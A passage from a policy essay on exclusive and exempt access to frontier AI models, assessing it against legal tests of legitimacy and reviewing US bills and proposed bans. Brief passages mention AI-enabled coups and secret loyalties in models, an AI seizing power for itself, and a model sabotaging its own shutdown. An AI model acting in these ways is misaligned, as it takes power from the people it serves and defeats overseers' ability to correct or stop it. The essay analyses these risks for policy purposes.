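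| A few people have exclusive access | Developers' staff use new models weeks before outsiders do, and open-weight models follow within about two to ten months | A lead large enough to overpower a state |

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models not to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several institutions so that no one has exclusive access. They also recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

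American policy follows this advice only in part. The Pentagon buys from several companies, but if officers misused a model like Claude Gov against their own government, the developer would probably not notice. A human soldier can refuse an unlawful order, so it matters a great deal whether an AI that replaces that soldier would refuse it too.

Studies of existing dictatorships give reasons to doubt that exemptions concentrate power. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI helps autocrats watch people but that they still need others to use force for them, and these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that surveillance systems flag innocent people, which creates grievances and swamps the security services with false alarms, and miss real opponents, which can give a regime false confidence.

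Lian's objection is convincing for today's AI, because no model can arrest a politician or hold a television station. It becomes weaker as machines take over those jobs, as Davidson and colleagues expect them to. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon robots can replace police and soldiers. AI errors could remain an obstacle for longer, because a group that relied on AI to identify its opponents during a coup would get only one attempt, and a wrong prediction could ruin it.

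One comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raises a different danger, that an AI used in a coup could take power for itself if it has goals of its own. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could cause an even worse outcome than the coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

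Rivals catch up quickly, which also makes a coup based on exclusive access alone harder. Plotters with a three-month lead would have to succeed before other developers, foreign governments and eventually the public had similar models. That protection would disappear if AI research sped up so much that a three-month lead was worth several years of today's progress. Davidson and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but nobody has observed such a lead.

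### Power that wide release would create

Releasing a model to everyone also shifts power, including to people who will use it to harm others. A gang that can shut down a hospital's computers has power over its patients without being accountable to voters. Leicht argues that modern states took weapons away from warlords and private armies, and have kept control of the most dangerous technologies since. If models as capable as today's best ones become free to download, and users can train the safeguards out of them, private groups will regain abilities that only states had. Leicht concludes that governments will restrict the models to prevent this, even if supporters of open release object.

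Part of this argument rests on observed events. Models have broken into real companies during tests, and the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Mozilla's published fixes into working exploits. Glasswing also gives the argument some support, because its members found and fixed far more flaws while access to Mythos was limited, and Mosk saw no increase in the number that attackers exploited. That result can't show what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Leicht's warning that similar models could help design new pathogens is also a forecast, though being wrong about it would do more harm.

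Wide release would also help hostile states. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so early access to Mythos favoured American companies and, in June, some of America's allies. Mosk treats this as a kind of private export control that leaves software more secure in some countries than in others. A Chinese company would see that as concentrating power in American hands. An American official would answer that publishing the model would have given it to Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies on the same day as everyone else. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether one is more worried about American power or about Chinese and Russian power.

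Governments also need exemptions to keep AI companies in check. A state without access to the best models has to rely on what a developer says they can do. In June, Commerce's own specialists could examine Fable 5's safeguards. The danger is greater if companies keep their strongest models for their own staff. Their executives could then have the kind of lead that worries Davidson and colleagues, who count the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters. A government that could test such a model, and use it to protect its own networks, would be harder to overpower.

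This argument supports giving governments access, but it does not require letting them keep others out. Leicht, who expects tighter restrictions, worries about that power to exclude. Unlike the encryption software of the 1990s, the strongest AI depends on scarce chips and large data centres that a state can find and regulate. A government with the best models could also use them to monitor everyone else's AI development and stay ahead. Leicht fears that its control could then sustain itself, especially once intelligence agencies classify the information that others would need to challenge them.

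So far, foreign developers have limited that risk. The US government can order Anthropic to switch off a model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A stable monopoly would require much stronger control over chips, an agreement with China, or a lead that keeps growing. Restrictions inside the United States could still concentrate power over Americans long before anyone had a global monopoly.

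Supporters and critics of restriction disagree more about the danger than about the remedy. Davidson and colleagues want several institutions, but not everyone, to have the strongest models. Leicht accepts restrictions but wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share authority over them. Most known recipients of Mythos are companies or agencies in a government's executive branch. Neither Anthropic nor the press seems to have named a court or legislature among them. If the US exemptions stay that way, the president's agencies will be able to examine what the companies build, but Congress will have to rely on those agencies to learn what the models can do.

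## What would make an exemption legitimate

Governments granted licences, permits and favours long before AI existed, and lawyers have developed tests to tell a fair system from an arbitrary one. These tests can show whether a hospital that was denied Mythos 5 has good reason to accept the decision, but not whether it should have been given the model.

### Seven tests

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who fails to make law in eight different ways. For example, he decides disputes without any general rule, and he writes a code but keeps it secret. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies similar ideas to agencies, which generally have to publish their rules, briefly explain refusals and defend their decisions in court. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions.

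For exemptions, these ideas suggest seven tests:

1. Legal basis: a law gives whoever grants the exemption the power to grant it. Otherwise nobody can tell where that power ends.
2. Published criteria: applicants can read the standard before they apply, and outsiders can check decisions against it.
3. Like cases treated alike: two organisations with the same need and equally good security get the same answer, even if only one has friends in the White House.
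4. Reasons: a rejected applicant learns why, and can correct a mistake or fix a weakness.
5. Appeal: someone other than the original decision-maker can change the result.
6. Expiry: the exemption ends on a set date unless someone renews it.
7. Outside review: an independent body with access to the records checks the whole list from time to time. Appeals can't do this job, because no company complains that it got in too easily.

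A private company can normally turn away a customer without passing any of these tests. But English and American courts long required innkeepers and ferry operators to serve all comers on reasonable terms, because a traveller often had nowhere else to go. A defender who needs a model like Mythos has about three developers to choose from, which supports holding those developers to similar standards. The case is stronger when officials help them decide who gets access.

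### Lakewood and licensing without standards

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the US Supreme Court explained why a permit system needs standards. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public pavements. The mayor had to give a reason for a refusal, but the ordinance did not limit the possible reasons. The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three.

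Justice William Brennan's majority opinion warned that a publisher that has to return to the mayor every year may soften its coverage to stay in favour. And if the mayor refuses a permit, a judge with no standard to apply can't tell censorship from an honest decision about the use of pavements. The city promised that the mayor would act only for the public good, but the Court required limits in the text, in a binding interpretation or in settled practice. Because the harm begins before any refusal, a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that nobody has a constitutional right to put a newspaper box on city property, so the city could have banned the boxes.

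The rule covers only licences closely connected to expression. Brennan distinguished newspaper boxes from soft-drink machines, whose owners are not selling ideas. Most would-be trusted partners are closer to the soft-drink seller. A water company scanning its own code, for example, is not expressing anything. A developer that wants to publish weights has a better claim, though *Bernstein* would give it little support. The law is unsettled for a developer selling hosted access. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

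The First Amendment binds governments, not companies, so *Lakewood* does not apply to Anthropic's own choices. But officials can't always avoid the amendment by working through a company. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing someone's speech. If the White House made a developer drop a partner for criticising the president, and the partner found out, it could sue.

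*Lakewood* therefore gives most rejected applicants no case, but Brennan's reasoning still describes their situation well. OpenAI and Anthropic need officials' goodwill for each new model, much as the Plain Dealer needed the mayor's each year, and without a standard, nobody can check whether a refusal was justified. Congress could require standards by statute without waiting for a court to decide whether a model's output counts as speech.

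### When officials need secrecy or speed

Requiring a full hearing before every decision would sometimes be dangerous. Officials may know from an informant that an applicant works for a foreign spy service, and honestly explaining a refusal could expose the informant. They may also learn that a model's safeguards have failed and need to act before a hearing can be held.

American courts settle such conflicts by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the interest a person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden of that safeguard on the government. In an emergency, this usually favours acting first and holding the hearing soon afterwards. It rarely favours skipping the hearing, because a late hearing still corrects mistakes and adds little burden.

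Secrecy is harder to reconcile with review, but the US government has tried several ways to combine them. Of these, security clearances are the closest to a trusted-partner list. The government publishes thirteen guidelines for deciding who gets a clearance, covering matters such as debts and foreign ties. Under a 1995 executive order, people refused a clearance get an explanation as detailed as national security permits. They can reply to it and appeal to a panel.

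These procedures work only if officials follow them. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, after a hearing in which his lawyers could not see all the evidence. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department cancelled that decision because the commission had broken its own rules. Judges rarely provide a faster remedy. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that an employment board could not review the merits of a refused clearance.

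The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has real judges but meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 it approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public found out in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the statute the government relied on had never allowed the programme. Congress then told the secret court to bring in outside lawyers with security clearances when a case raises a new question of law, unless the judges find that inappropriate.

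Inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from inside, can see files that judges never see. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The secret court had approved all four. But inspectors general are easier to remove than judges. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. In September, a judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

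The US No Fly List shows how much a government can disclose without naming an informant. Officials once refused to tell travellers whether they were on it. After a federal judge in Oregon found this unconstitutional in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the government began telling Americans on the list their status and, where it can, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

Commerce could have treated the organisations missing from Annex A the same way. It could have published its criteria, told each applicant privately whether it was on the list, and summarised the reason for any refusal. An inspector with clearance could have checked a sample of the files. None of these steps would have revealed a source or delayed the first approvals. A single reviewer would be a weak safeguard, though, because the secret court missed what the inspector found and a president could dismiss the inspector.

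### Five arrangements compared

The judgements in the table apply to Project Glasswing as Anthropic ran it before October 2026 and to the banks' encryption exemption as it stood in September 1998. "Unclear" means secrecy prevents a judgement.

| Test | Project Glasswing | Annex A | Trusted-partner framework | AI Act's military carve-out | Encryption exemption for banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
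| Legal basis | Yes: a company may choose its customers | Partly: the statute covers exports, and using a hosted model may not be one | Partly: an executive order, with no statute behind a mandatory permit | Yes: legislators put it in Article 2(3) | Yes: formal export regulations |
| Published criteria | Partly: one broad criterion, in June | No: "diversion risks", unexplained | No: the rules are secret | Partly: the text is public but does not define national security | Yes: the rules named the types of institution and the countries |
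| Like cases alike | Unclear: most names are secret | No: a German bank stayed barred however good its security | Unclear: the names are secret | Partly: one rule for every supplier, but each state applies the label itself | Partly: merchants with similar needs had to wait |
| Reasons | No: none published for individual choices | No: the letter did not explain its entries | No: the order requires none | No: nobody has to justify the label in advance | Partly: officials defended the policy but rejected Triple-DES without explanation |
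| Appeal | No: only to Anthropic | No: Congress has closed off most lawsuits | No: the order creates no enforceable rights | Partly: a court can reject the label if someone learns of the use | No: an applicant could not go to court |
| Expiry | No: exclusive access had no end date | No: Commerce set no date, though it lifted the controls after four days | Partly: 30 days for the government's review, no limit on exclusive access | No: it is permanent | No: it lasted until a wider exemption replaced it |
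| Outside review | No: outsiders could check some results but not the choice of members | No: no independent check is known | No: a lawsuit produced only a list of withheld records | Partly: it depends on each state's courts and watchdogs | Yes: a committee with cleared members studied the policy for Congress |

The banks' exemption does best, even though it belonged to a licensing system that the *Bernstein* judges condemned. It publicly defined the class of exempt users, so insurers could see that they were excluded and argue for inclusion, and they joined the class three months later. But doing well by these standards doesn't guarantee that an exemption works, as the Fortify program showed.

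Annex A scores worst, but it lasted only four days. The trusted-partner framework scores almost as badly and matters more, because officials have used it for months and companies that hope to join the list have good reason not to complain.

Glasswing came closer to meeting the criteria for legitimacy in October, when Anthropic published its access tiers and target times for decisions. The only thing still missing is a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

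### Whom the proposals would exempt

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes the most direct fix to the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a water supply, rather than on whether a developer nominated it.

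The plan also addresses the NSA's power both to help set the threshold for covered models and to decide which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models before cleared agencies made the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them. The centres would therefore be better at catching the NSA's technical errors than at stopping it from keeping a model for itself. The two changes would meet the test of published criteria and part of the test of outside review, but a rejected applicant, such as a water company, would still need somewhere to appeal.

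The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including its use by the developer's own staff. The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or means of access, and so could exempt others. The bill gives no criteria for choosing whom to exempt.

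It does much better on reasons and expiry:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Hearing | On request, with a decision within 30 days | After the hearing or the deadline for requesting one |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order follows | Yes, on an expedited schedule |
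| Notice to Congress | Within three days | Within three days |

The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under this bill, Commerce could issue a similar order and withdraw it before a judge could consider whether it was reasonable. Commerce would at least have to describe the danger with some precision, which Lutnick did not do in his letter.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an informal restriction that ignored the procedure, but the bill doesn't give that right to the developer's rejected customers. Commerce might also avoid the procedure by citing a different danger, such as the risk of diversion to foreign spies that it cited in June. The Center for American Progress has a better answer to that problem: require disclosure and court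 review whatever legal authority an administration uses.

Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so lawful military use alone could not justify an emergency order. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years face the heaviest duties, including continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. That would give the department a source of warnings other than a developer's investors or rivals.

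The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to act after a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

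This bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It covers only companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that kept its strongest model for its own staff only would probably fall outside the bill, as would one that only published weights. The bill has no exception for models that the armed forces use, so the Secretary could order a company to switch off a system that soldiers depend on, although the bill tells officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

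Neither bill had become law by early December, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal restricts what developers build rather than who may use it, so it needs no list of approved customers. The main exemption would be for developers that didn't sign the agreement.

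The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it before anyone outside the company has access to a model, so a limit could cover models used only internally. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. If Kaplan is right, the limit would in effect exempt models that gain their abilities in ways perplexity doesn't detect. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it published its own figures and offered to work on the idea.

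Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that their bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or one that could destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also halt work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

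The ban covers internal use as well as public release. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies are already building, which seems right given the sponsors' description.

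It is less clear whether the ban would bind the armed forces. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), applies it to any "person or entity" and mentions no military exception. But American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Unless the bill's definitions clearly include federal agencies, the Pentagon could argue that it is exempt. Its contractors could not make that argument, and the Pentagon would struggle to build a banned system without them. Adding a sentence that names the armed forces would remove the doubt.

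Some people reject any exemption for states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". They reason that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a careful, well-meaning owner is in as much danger as a criminal. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill and thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

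This argument is strong for a system that nobody can control, but much weaker for a model like Mythos 5, whose danger depends mainly on who uses it. A bank that uses Mythos to fix its software, for example, makes other people safer. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone will be able to control the next models. Someone who expects to lose control of them has no reason to exempt even the most trustworthy partner.

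The main objection is that a state might obey the ban while its rivals cheat. Sanders and Casar propose that the United States seek international agreements. Such an agreement could exempt some states or none, and there are older treaties of both kinds. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and other members have resented this ever since. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 exempts no member, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

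A ban on superintelligence would need inspectors who could examine forbidden systems. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Its staff would need an exemption for that work, published limits on what they could do with these systems, and someone outside the department to check that they had destroyed the systems.
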